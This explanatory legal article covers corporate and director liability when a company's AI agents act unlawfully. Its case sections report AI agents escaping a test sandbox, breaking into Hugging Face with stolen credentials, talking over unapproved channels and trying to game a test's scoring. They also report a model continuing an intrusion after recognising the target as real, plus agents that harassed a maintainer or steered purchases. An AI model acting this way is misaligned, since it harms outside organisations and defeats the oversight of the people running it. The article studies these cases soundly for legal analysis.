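# Corporate liability and board oversight when a company's own AI agents break the law or a contract

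## The company, its directors and its AI agents in law

Corporate liability for AI agents is the area of law that decides who must pay or be punished when software acting for a company breaks the law or a contract. The company may be liable to outsiders, such as customers, suppliers or the owner of a computer system that the software broke into. Its directors and officers may be liable to the company if they failed to oversee the company's conduct. Few US statutes or court decisions mention AI agents, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, so courts and regulators start from older rules about employees, contracts, accidents and computer access.

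### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code. Conventional software follows steps that a programmer fixed beforehand, whereas an AI agent works out the steps itself. It gathers information, makes a plan, uses other programs and changes course when something fails. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a client advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, explains the legal risk that follows. Because the software chooses the method, it may choose one that neither its maker nor its user foresaw or allowed, even while doing an entirely legitimate task.

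According to Baker McKenzie, AI agents differ from earlier AI products in that they can act. A chatbot that explains a refund policy produces text, and disputes about it tend to concern that text. An AI agent that handles complaints can send the money, log in to another company's website, or commit its owner to a purchase, and laws governing conduct apply to each of those acts.

How much an AI agent can do depends on what people have given it, such as passwords, a spending limit, access to company files or a channel to customers. Two companies often share those choices. The developer builds the model or the AI agent, trains the model and sets the restraints that come with it. The deployer uses the AI agent in its own business, picks the task, grants access and decides how often a person checks the results. One company can be both, as OpenAI was when its own AI agents broke into another company's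 systems in July 2026.

The word "agent" also has a much older legal meaning. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. A literary agent, for example, acts for a novelist, who is the principal. Here, "legal agent" means such a person, as distinct from the software, which cannot be a legal agent because it is not a person.

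### Why nobody can sue the AI agent

Burges Salmon's *Should AI be given legal personality* describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, including owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued in one's own name. Humans and companies have legal personality, but AI systems do not. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), an AI system has no rights or duties of its own under current US law, which has not yet settled whether such a system is a product, a service, a platform or something else.

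An AI agent cannot be a defendant. It has no money of its own to pay damages, and a court cannot fine or imprison it. The victim or prosecutor must instead find a person or company that is legally responsible for what happened, usually the deployer and sometimes the developer.

Several states have passed statutes that deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho passed the first in 2022. Its law, which *Idaho Legislation* reprints, also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but does not change the existing legal status of corporations. North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since enacted their own bans. AI Frontiers observes that these statutes change little for now, because AI systems already had no legal rights or duties. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood later.

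Some scholars are open to giving AI systems legal personality. According to AI Frontiers, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein see a use in letting advanced AI systems hold property and make contracts, because the law could then hold the systems themselves to account by putting their assets at risk. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform there, has also raised legal personality as a "perhaps radical" option. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission noted that someone would first have to create a way to sanction an AI system for a crime. AI Frontiers concedes that a badly drafted law could let the companies behind an AI system escape responsibility for it. US law has not granted AI systems legal personality, so the company remains the defendant.

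### Two lines of liability

The company itself may be liable to outsiders. A supplier may sue on a contract the AI agent signed, a customer or competitor may sue over harm it caused, and a government agency or prosecutor may seek a fine, a court order or a conviction. A company can be liable for harm in two main ways. Vicarious liability makes it pay for a wrong that someone else committed, even if the company was not at fault. For example, a delivery firm pays when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the job. Direct liability makes a company pay for its own fault, such as giving a van to a driver it knew was drunk.

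Shareholders elect a board of directors to supervise the business, and officers, such as the chief executive or the general counsel, run it from day to day. Directors and officers owe their duties to the company, not to the customer or rival whom an AI agent harmed, although the victim can also bring a claim against a director who personally took part in the wrong. If the company pays damages or a fine, it may have a claim against the directors or officers whose failure let the loss happen.

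Boards seldom sue their own members, so the law allows a shareholder to sue on the company's behalf. This is called a derivative suit, and any money recovered normally goes to the company. In Delaware, such a suit may allege that directors or officers failed in bad faith to oversee legal compliance. Lawyers call this an oversight claim, or a Caremark claim after the 1996 decision it grew out of. Delaware law matters because many large US companies are incorporated there, and the state of incorporation generally supplies the law on directors' duties, wherever the company does business.

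A single event can lead to both kinds of claim, with different results. An injured customer may win against the company by showing that a few employees were careless, but a shareholder with an oversight claim has to show that the directors or officers themselves acted in bad faith.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented real case began as a safety test in which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, measured how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the AI agents away from the internet and OpenAI's other systems. In July 2026, AI agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed" in *The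 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The scale of the attack on Hugging Face is known mainly from an outside inquiry. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 of them made contact with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 separate actions, according to its forensic summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces.

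Accounts of the incident give its length as either two and a half days, counting only the break-in at Hugging Face, or four and a half, counting preparation on other companies' systems as well. The longer figure covers all the actions that Hugging Face recovered, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own production systems to July 11–13. That fits Hugging Face's count of roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* on a discussion forum.

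During that time, according to OpenAI, the AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and other credentials, read limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary, the only customer content they opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the AI agents had also used four accounts on four other online services.

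Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model, and the company reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until July 19. On July 20 it connected that activity with the intrusion and informed Hugging Face, and on July 21 it made its role public.

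OpenAI's technical report describes earlier signs inside the company. In late May, an internal team saw an AI agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity. Responders traced it to AI agents in the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that AI agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7. The leaders of incident response did not then know how much the AI agents' communications mattered. OpenAI accepts, in hindsight, that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

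Every account describes the AI agents as trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face inferred that they were looking for the answers. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to more than a thousand transcripts, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scoring worked. Some of the models' reasoning text also concerned permission. One passage that OpenAI published described the attack on an outside company as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of solving the task.

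California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after an investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

### Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement prompted a rival developer, Anthropic, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April, and affected three organizations. In the most serious, Claude reached a company's credentials and a database holding several hundred rows of live business data. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact by publication had not noticed anything.

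The cause was more mundane than in OpenAI's case, where the AI agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment with it. Anthropic therefore classes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' training. The company has an interest in that reading, and facts from its own account complicate it. One older model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the target as real in its reasoning and carried on in all four of its runs. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it had already broken in by then.

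Another case followed within days. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

### A travel seller's AI agent

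All of these incidents happened in security tests at organizations that specialize in AI. Most deployers will meet the same legal questions in duller surroundings. Suppose that a Delaware corporation sells flights and hotel rooms online. It runs an AI agent that may issue refunds under the company's refund policy and may sign contracts with suppliers worth up to $50,000. No employee tells the AI agent to break any rule. Over a few months, the following happens:

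- (a) The AI agent promises a customer a refund that the company's policy forbids.
- (b) It signs a contract with a hotel for $70,000, which is $20,000 over its limit.
- (c) It finds a password in a shared file and uses it to read a rival's fares.
- (d) Before these events, three warnings about the AI agent had reached the compliance team, the employees who check that the company obeys the law. None of the three had reached the board.

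## Whether a company answers for an AI agent as it does for an employee

Respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", is the form of vicarious liability that makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in their work. The employer's own care is no defense, so a delivery firm whose driver carelessly hits a cyclist must pay even if it trained and supervised the driver well. If the rule covered AI agents, a deployer would be liable for their wrongs however carefully it had set them up. But courts developed the rule for human workers, and it fits AI agents badly.

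### The parts of the rule

US courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarized the case law on principals and their legal agents. Courts may depart from it because it is not a statute. Section 2.04 makes an employer liable for torts that its employees commit while acting within the scope of their employment. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or trespass, for which the victim can claim damages. The victim must therefore show an employment relationship, a tort by the employee, and a connection between the tort and the job.

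Under Section 7.03, a principal is directly rather than vicariously liable if, for example, it authorized the wrongful act, approved it afterwards, or was careless in choosing or supervising the legal agent. The section also makes a principal vicariously liable for a tort by a legal agent who is not an employee, if the agent appeared to outsiders to have the principal's authority when committing it.

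Under section 7.07, an employee is a legal agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. A firm that has the right to tell its drivers which road to take is therefore their employer even if it never does so. An independent contractor, such as a roofing company that a homeowner hires, agrees to produce a result and chooses the methods. The person who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's torts, as Yao explains in *Acting with AI* (2026).

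An employee is a kind of legal agent, so employment must also meet the general definition of agency, which requires both sides to consent. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that software, unlike a human legal agent, never agrees to anything.

An employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or engaging in other conduct subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside the scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Disobeying orders does not by itself take an act outside the scope, so a driver who speeds against orders to finish the day's deliveries is still acting within it.

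### Frolic, detour and foreseeable risk

Lawyers call an employee's departures from the job detours or frolics. An employer is liable for a crash if its driver was on a detour, such as going two streets out of the way for a coffee, but not if the driver was on a frolic, such as taking the van to another city to see a friend. In cases between these, courts look at how far the employee strayed, for how long and why. The term "frolic" goes back to Joel v. Morison (1834), an English case about a servant with a horse and cart.

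In Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States (1968), a federal appeals court in New York put much less weight on the employee's reasons. A Coast Guard ship was being repaired in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. A seaman came back drunk from shore leave and turned wheels on the drydock wall that opened its valves. The tanks on one side flooded, and the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall. The seaman was plainly not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable for the damage.

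Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that a business cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are characteristic of its activities. The Coast Guard housed its crew on a ship in someone else's drydock, and sailors returning drunk at night were a characteristic risk of that arrangement. The employer was liable because its activity could be expected, over the long run, to cause harm of this general sort, whether or not it had foreseen this particular act or neglected a precaution against it. Friendly added that the government would not have been liable if the seaman had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because the Coast Guard's activities added nothing to the ordinary risk that a drunk customer poses to a bar.

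The Restatement's later wording still refers to the employee's purpose, so the two tests can lead to different results. This difference matters for software because a court can assess the risks an activity tends to create without deciding what the worker wanted.

### Where an AI agent does not fit

Section 1.04 of the Restatement limits "persons" to individuals, organizations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. A comment on that section states that a computer program cannot act as a principal or as a legal agent. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in ways that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. The comment, written in 2006, describes the law "at present", which leaves room for change, but the law on this point has not changed since.

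The Restatement treats software as an instrument, which affects what a victim has to prove. If a builder's crane drops a load on a parked car, the builder is not vicariously liable for the crane. The car's owner has to show that someone operated or maintained the crane carelessly, that the crane was defective, or that some stricter rule applies. Even if an AI agent picks its own methods, which a crane cannot do, the victim has to prove the same things under the Restatement.

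Even if a court overlooked the problem of personhood, it would still need an underlying wrong. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a worker's wrong, and harm alone is not a wrong. If a delivery driver is driving with perfect care when a cyclist swerves into the van, the driver has committed no tort, so the employer is not vicariously liable. An AI agent cannot commit a tort in the strict sense, because the law imposes no duties on it. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, a post from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. Huberman (2021) similarly says in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* that tort law treats harm a machine causes through its own learned behavior much like harm from a natural event, and the victim bears the loss.

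Sometimes a human employee is also at fault. If an engineer carelessly gave the AI agent access to a payment system, respondeat superior applies to that carelessness as it would to any employee's, and no theory about software is needed. The doctrine leaves a gap when every human involved behaved reasonably and the AI agent caused harm anyway.

The third difficulty is that several parties share control of an AI agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, identifies four parties that shape what an agent does. One company trains the model, another may host it and add standing instructions, a third may build a product around it, and the user gives it a task. Employment law has some experience with shared control, such as when an agency lends a worker to a client. But the worker can usually tell the agency's instructions from the client's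 and report a conflict. A developer influences an AI agent partly through training that finished months earlier, and the deployer may be unable to see that influence.

### Treating the software as a worker

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat some algorithms as employees of the company that uses them. Under this "Labor Model", which Brady summarizes in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a company answers for an algorithm if it substantially controls and benefits from it. The argument is based on the job the software does within the firm. The software's lack of a mind is not decisive, because the law already attributes knowledge and intent to corporations, which have no minds either. In a 2025 survey that Brady cites, almost 40% of companies aimed to replace part of their workforce with AI. Without something like the Labor Model, a company could reduce its liability by giving a clerk's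 job to a program.

Brady objects that the analogy to an employee misdescribes the software. In criminal cases, respondeat superior generally requires that the employee meant to benefit the company, and an AI system has no such intention. A rogue employee departs from what the company designed, but Brady regards an AI system's conduct as inseparable from that design and would prefer to treat the system as part of the company itself. This objection best fits firms that build their own closed systems, because a deployer that rents its model from a developer did not design most of what the model does.

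Brady also points to Barfield v. New York City Health and Hospitals Corp. (2008), in which a federal appeals court looked at the economic reality of a working relationship to decide who was an employer. The case helps Diamantis less than it seems to, because it concerned overtime pay under a statute that defines employment more broadly than tort law does. The Labor Model also does not explain the underlying wrong, since calling a program an employee does not give it a duty of care.

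Huberman reaches a similar conclusion by reasoning from the purposes of tort law. The article is about machines that move in the physical world, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, but most of the reasoning applies to software. Huberman finds that ordinary negligence often fails because nobody could have foreseen what a learning system would do. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is also a poor fit, since a self-driving car may be safer than a human driver and is hardly comparable to explosives. Without another rule, victims who did nothing wrong would bear the losses from accidents that the machines cause. Huberman would therefore make deployers vicariously liable for tortious harm that a machine causes in the course of its deployment, a phrase modeled on the scope of employment.

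Huberman proposes a new legal category, "pure legal agents", for machines that could legally act for a deployer without being persons. A court would judge a machine's conduct by taking what philosophers call an intentional stance, which means interpreting its behavior as if the machine had aims. The advantage is that the machine would need neither rights nor property, and the deployer would be liable only for tortious conduct.

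The main obstacle to treating an AI agent as a legal agent is the accepted definition of agency. The Restatement requires a second person who consents, and a court would have to drop both requirements. *Agents Aren't Agents* also argues that the duties of a human legal agent exist to restrain a self-interested person who serves one principal, whereas an AI model follows rules from several companies at once and is not deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. This is a strong argument against expecting loyalty from software, but a weaker one against making the deployer pay, because vicarious liability protects the victim regardless of how loyal the worker was.

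### Finding a wrong for the company to answer for

One way to establish the underlying wrong is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, which LawAI calls the "fictive" approach. Saying that an AI agent trespassed would then mean that its actions would have been a trespass if a person had taken them. The approach needs no new legal status, and it matches how people already talk. Lawyers reason similarly about immunity, since they can discuss whether a king acted lawfully even if no court may try him.

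Existing law contains a related test. Section 7.04 of the Restatement makes a principal liable for an act it authorized if the act would have been a tort had the principal done it personally, even if the legal agent committed no tort. The section covers only authorized acts of legal agents, so it does not apply to an AI agent that breaks rules on its own. Still, the section shows that courts can already judge conduct by imagining a different person in the actor's place.

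LawAI nevertheless prefers to give AI agents actual legal duties, without giving them rights, mainly because the comparison with humans may fail. AI agents may soon copy themselves and hand tasks to the copies, deal with hundreds of people at once, erase their own memories, or communicate in artificial languages. A jury would struggle to decide whether a human who did such things would have acted carelessly. The comparison also fails for any future law that applies only to AI agents, since no human could break it. If AI agents had actual duties, they could literally commit torts, which respondeat superior requires.

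The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that comparing AI agents to people can still be useful. The agents far outnumbered any ordinary gang of hackers, but running code on another company's servers with its stolen passwords is a familiar wrong when people do it. Cases about carelessness will be harder, because a court has to decide how much a reasonable person would have noticed, and an AI agent may have read ten thousand documents in the preceding minute.

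Giving AI agents duties would probably take legislation. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that programming software to act dutifully does not place it under a legal duty. A duty also has little direct effect on something that owns nothing, though this matters less for respondeat superior, because the rule exists to reach the employer's money. But if the employer pays either way, the new status gives a court little that the human comparison does not. LawAI itself accepts that courts could use the fictive approach for vicarious liability, and that approach looks like the smaller and more likely step in the near future.

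Some scholars would impose liability without an underlying wrong. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that human and machine contributions become so entangled that courts often cannot trace harm to either, and proposes strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors. Victims would not have to identify a wrong, but a deployer would have to pay for some accidents that would create no liability if a careful employee had caused them.

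### When an AI agent drifts

Yao starts from the scope of the work, using the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that intentional action rests on plans that organize what a person does over time. Yao uses the theory to find the point where an AI agent left the plan its user had endorsed, without suggesting that AI agents really share plans with people. The main evidence is the log, a timestamped record of instructions, reasoning steps and actions.

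For each harmful step, Yao would have a court put four questions to the log:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the AI agent's stated abilities and permissions?
- Did the AI agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

If an unauthorized step can be traced back to the user's goal, Yao applies the test that separates employees from independent contractors. A user who states only a goal leaves the methods to the AI agent, as a homeowner leaves them to a roofer. Liability then tends to fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent free to take dangerous steps.

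If no chain exists, the AI agent has replaced the goal, which Yao calls a "computational frolic". Liability then shifts from the user, who is no longer vicariously liable, to the developer under strict product liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay without proof of carelessness. Yao's main example is an AI companion that drifts over many conversations into encouraging self-harm, though the user never asked for this. The example is drawn from lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

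In another example, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work, and had not read the post before it appeared. Yao treats the original assignment as ordinary delegation and the attack as a shift toward drift. The operator's share of liability depends on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs.

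This is the easiest of the proposals for a court to apply, because a judge can check a log without deciding what a model "intended". Its treatment of frolics is less convincing. An employee on a frolic is pursuing a private purpose, and the victim can still sue the employee. An AI agent has no private purposes and no money to pay damages. If drift ended the deployer's liability, a deployer would be safest from claims when its AI agent strayed furthest. The product claim against the developer would not always compensate the victim, because product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property, and many wrongs by AI agents cause only financial loss. Under Bushey, a court could treat drift as a characteristic risk of using software that chooses its own methods, and keep the deployer liable.

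The comparison with contractors has a similar problem. The test in Section 7.07 is whether the principal has the right to control the work, and a business that can rewrite an AI agent's instructions, limit its access and stop it at any moment has a great deal of control, whether or not it exercises that control. A consumer who types one sentence into someone else's product has much less, so Yao's argument is stronger in that case.

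Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions. Yao also acknowledges that the company facing liability often controls the log, and proposes holding missing or incomplete records against whoever was responsible for keeping them.

### A company for each AI agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with the more basic problem of working out which AI agent did what. In its imagined example, a man lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Months later, the FBI arrives because the man's network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and the rest all claim to have followed instructions.

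The article distinguishes "thin" identity, which links each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another so that the law can penalize the right one. Vicarious liability needs only thin identity. Nobody had to work out which of OpenAI's AI agents sent a given command to Hugging Face before asking OpenAI to answer for it. Thin identity becomes difficult to establish when AI agents from several companies work together, as in the internet example.

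Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that AI systems run and humans own. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Every official action would need a digital certificate, which the AI manager could share in limited form with other AI agents, so any certified action would be traceable to an A-corp and its registered owners. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so an A-corp that paid damages would have less left to pursue its own goals. They therefore expect AI managers to supervise their subordinates carefully, and they expect badly run A-corps to go out of business.

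An A-corp would supply both the legal person and the legal duty that an AI agent lacks, since it could commit a tort like any other corporation. But it might leave victims worse off. Respondeat superior makes an employer pay without proof that the employer was at fault, whereas the owners of an A-corp could be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. A company could also put its riskiest AI agents into A-corps with little money, unless the law required minimum capital or insurance. A-corps would need new legislation in any case, since Delaware, for instance, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

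### Developers in the background

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, doubts that a rule about one principal and one legal agent can describe these arrangements at all. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep a lasting, extensive and largely hidden influence over an AI agent while it supposedly acts for its user. Riedl and Desai give an example of how such influence can affect a purchase. A user wants an item for under $500, and the AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450. The agent buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

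Lee would adapt agency law to cover developers rather than abandon it. The argument for this is that a rule aimed only at the deployer may miss the company best able to prevent the harm. But a developer does not assign the deployer's tasks and may know nothing about them. Section 7.07 requires control over the work itself, which is more than the influence every toolmaker has over how people use its tools. If influence were enough, a developer could be vicariously liable for conduct in thousands of businesses it has never heard of. A court would have to distinguish a developer that runs the AI agent day to day from one that only sold the model.

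*Agents Aren't Agents* proposes a simpler arrangement for services that act on a customer's behalf. The company providing the service would become the customer's legal agent and take full responsibility for what its AI agent does. A federal court in California has let a claim go forward on a comparable theory.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through websites that used screening software from Workday, which sells human resources software. Every application failed. According to the complaint, he once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. Mobley sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. The federal statutes involved apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer.

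In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main federal claims against Workday proceed. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that a company can be liable as an employer's legal agent if it takes on one of the employer's traditional functions. Employers had allegedly let Workday reject applicants or move them on to an interview, which is one such function. The judge had to take the allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling did not establish that Workday discriminated or was a legal agent. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because the complaint did not adequately allege that Workday found workers for employers.

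Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Lin replied that the statutes do not distinguish between "delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one". She relied on Spirt, a 1982 appeals court decision about a pension administrator that calculated higher payments for men than for women. The administrator was liable because the employer had delegated employee benefits to it, regardless of how it calculated the payments. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that produced the same unequal payments.

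At the hearing, the judge had also asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor secretly built a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers using it had no idea. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge concluded that if the vendor were not liable as a legal agent, apparently nobody would be. However, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, notes that the court did not count spreadsheets and email systems as agents, because employers delegate no responsibility to them.

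The legal agent in this theory is Workday, a corporation and therefore a person. The court did not hold that software can be a legal agent, so the ruling leaves the Restatement's comment intact. Mobley wants to hold Workday liable for its own conduct, so this is not a case of respondeat superior, which makes a principal liable for its legal agent's wrong. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Lin took the same view of California's discrimination law in June 2026. Under that law, Workday's liability does not depend on whether its customers are liable.

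The ruling is useful to companies with AI agents because it emphasizes function. When a vendor runs an AI agent that does a deployer's work, a court may treat the vendor as the deployer's legal agent even though software made the decisions. That would not automatically make the deployer liable for the vendor's torts, since most vendors would be independent contractors. The ruling also depends on the words "any agent" in particular statutes and on the principle that courts should read discrimination laws broadly, neither of which applies to a claim for trespass or negligence.

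The case is far from a verdict. By 2026, Mobley's remaining federal claims alleged disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring such claims, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let the company appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

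In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse class status for the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as a legal agent. It also argues that most people who joined have no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. The hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027.

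### The travel seller and the rival's fares

In act (c), the travel seller's AI agent found a password in a shared file and used it to read a rival's fares. If the rival sued under respondeat superior, the claim would fail at the start under the Restatement's comment on computer programs. But suppose the court accepted Diamantis's or Huberman's argument and asked how the law would treat a human who did the same. An employee who logged in to a competitor's system with a password found this way would probably have committed some wrong, although several of the possible wrongs require knowledge or intent.

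The dispute would then be about whether the login was within the scope of employment. The AI agent's assigned work was issuing refunds and signing contracts with suppliers, and nobody asked it to look at the rival's fares. If the log shows that it read them to judge whether a hotel's price was reasonable before signing, the login was an improper method of doing assigned work, like the driver's speeding. The seller also had the right to control the conduct, since it could have blocked the AI agent's access to the file or switched the agent off. Because a travel seller has an obvious use for a competitor's prices, it is also hard to argue that the login served no purpose of the employer. On those facts, the login falls within the scope of employment.

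Suppose instead that the AI agent read the fares while handling a refund that had nothing to do with them. Yao would probably call this a frolic. The seller would then no longer be vicariously liable, and the rival would be left with a product claim against the developer, which might be worth very little if the rival lost only business. The Restatement's purpose test is also hard to apply here, because no employee was pursuing a private aim.

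Bushey gives the rival a better argument, which is that misusing a stray password may be a characteristic risk of giving an AI agent both company files and a connection to other companies' systems. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic offer some support, since the AI agents in both obtained credentials while pursuing a goal. But those AI agents were taking hacking tests, and evidence about AI agents doing ordinary office work would help the rival more. The rival should also find out who left the password in the shared file. If that employee was careless and owed the rival a duty of care, the seller answers for the employee under the ordinary rule, and the court doesn't have to decide what an AI agent is.

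## Contracts and statements made by an AI agent

Breach of contract is easier to prove than a tort because the claimant does not have to show that anyone was at fault. A caterer who fails to deliver a promised lunch generally owes damages even if a well-maintained van broke down on the way. A supplier who sues over a contract that an AI agent signed therefore has to show that the contract exists and that the company failed to do what it required. The company's natural reply is that no contract exists because nobody at the company read or agreed to the terms. Courts and legislatures addressed that argument decades ago, when companies began to trade through much simpler machines.

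### An insurer's computer

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit considered a lapsed insurance policy that a computer had reinstated. Bockhorst, a driver in Kansas, had let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for six months' premium to State Farm's local representative and told him about the accident. The representative forwarded the check to the regional office but did not mention the accident or when the payment arrived. By Monday the claims staff knew what had happened, but nobody had entered it into the computer. The computer issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, about 44 minutes before the accident.

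State Farm first told Bockhorst on November 18 that he had no coverage. It argued that a computer had unavoidably produced its earlier notice, and that the company had never knowingly given up its right to deny him coverage. The court ruled for Bockhorst. "If the computer does not think like a man," Judge Murrah wrote, "it is man's fault." He traced the notice to employees who had left out important facts, and treated what the claims staff knew as the company's knowledge.

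That reasoning depends on human errors having caused the computer's error. An AI agent might sign an unwanted contract even if every employee had given it the right facts. The case also concerned waiver, the deliberate surrender of a known right, under Kansas law. Later statutes deal more directly with how software forms contracts and do not require a human error.

### The electronic-agent statutes

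The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) is a 1999 model law for the states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without review by an individual.

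An electronic agent is not a legal agent. The official comment describes it as a tool and states that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that AI might let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms, so a company cannot avoid a contract by arguing that nobody there agreed to it. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, such as a customer who clicks a button knowing that the click will complete an order. According to the comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Massachusetts enacted this section almost word for word (Massachusetts General Court, *Automated transactions;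 contracts*). UETA leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law. It applies only if the parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct.

Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Under the comment to that section, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. The claimant can prove the source in any manner, including through passwords or encryption keys, and the company can respond with evidence of forgery or hacking.

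One example in the comment is a computer programmed to order goods when inventory information falls within set parameters. An AI agent that buys goods outside its parameters is a harder case. A court would probably still attribute the order to the company because it came from the company's tool. But under section 9, the order's legal effect depends on the circumstances and other law, including the law on authority.

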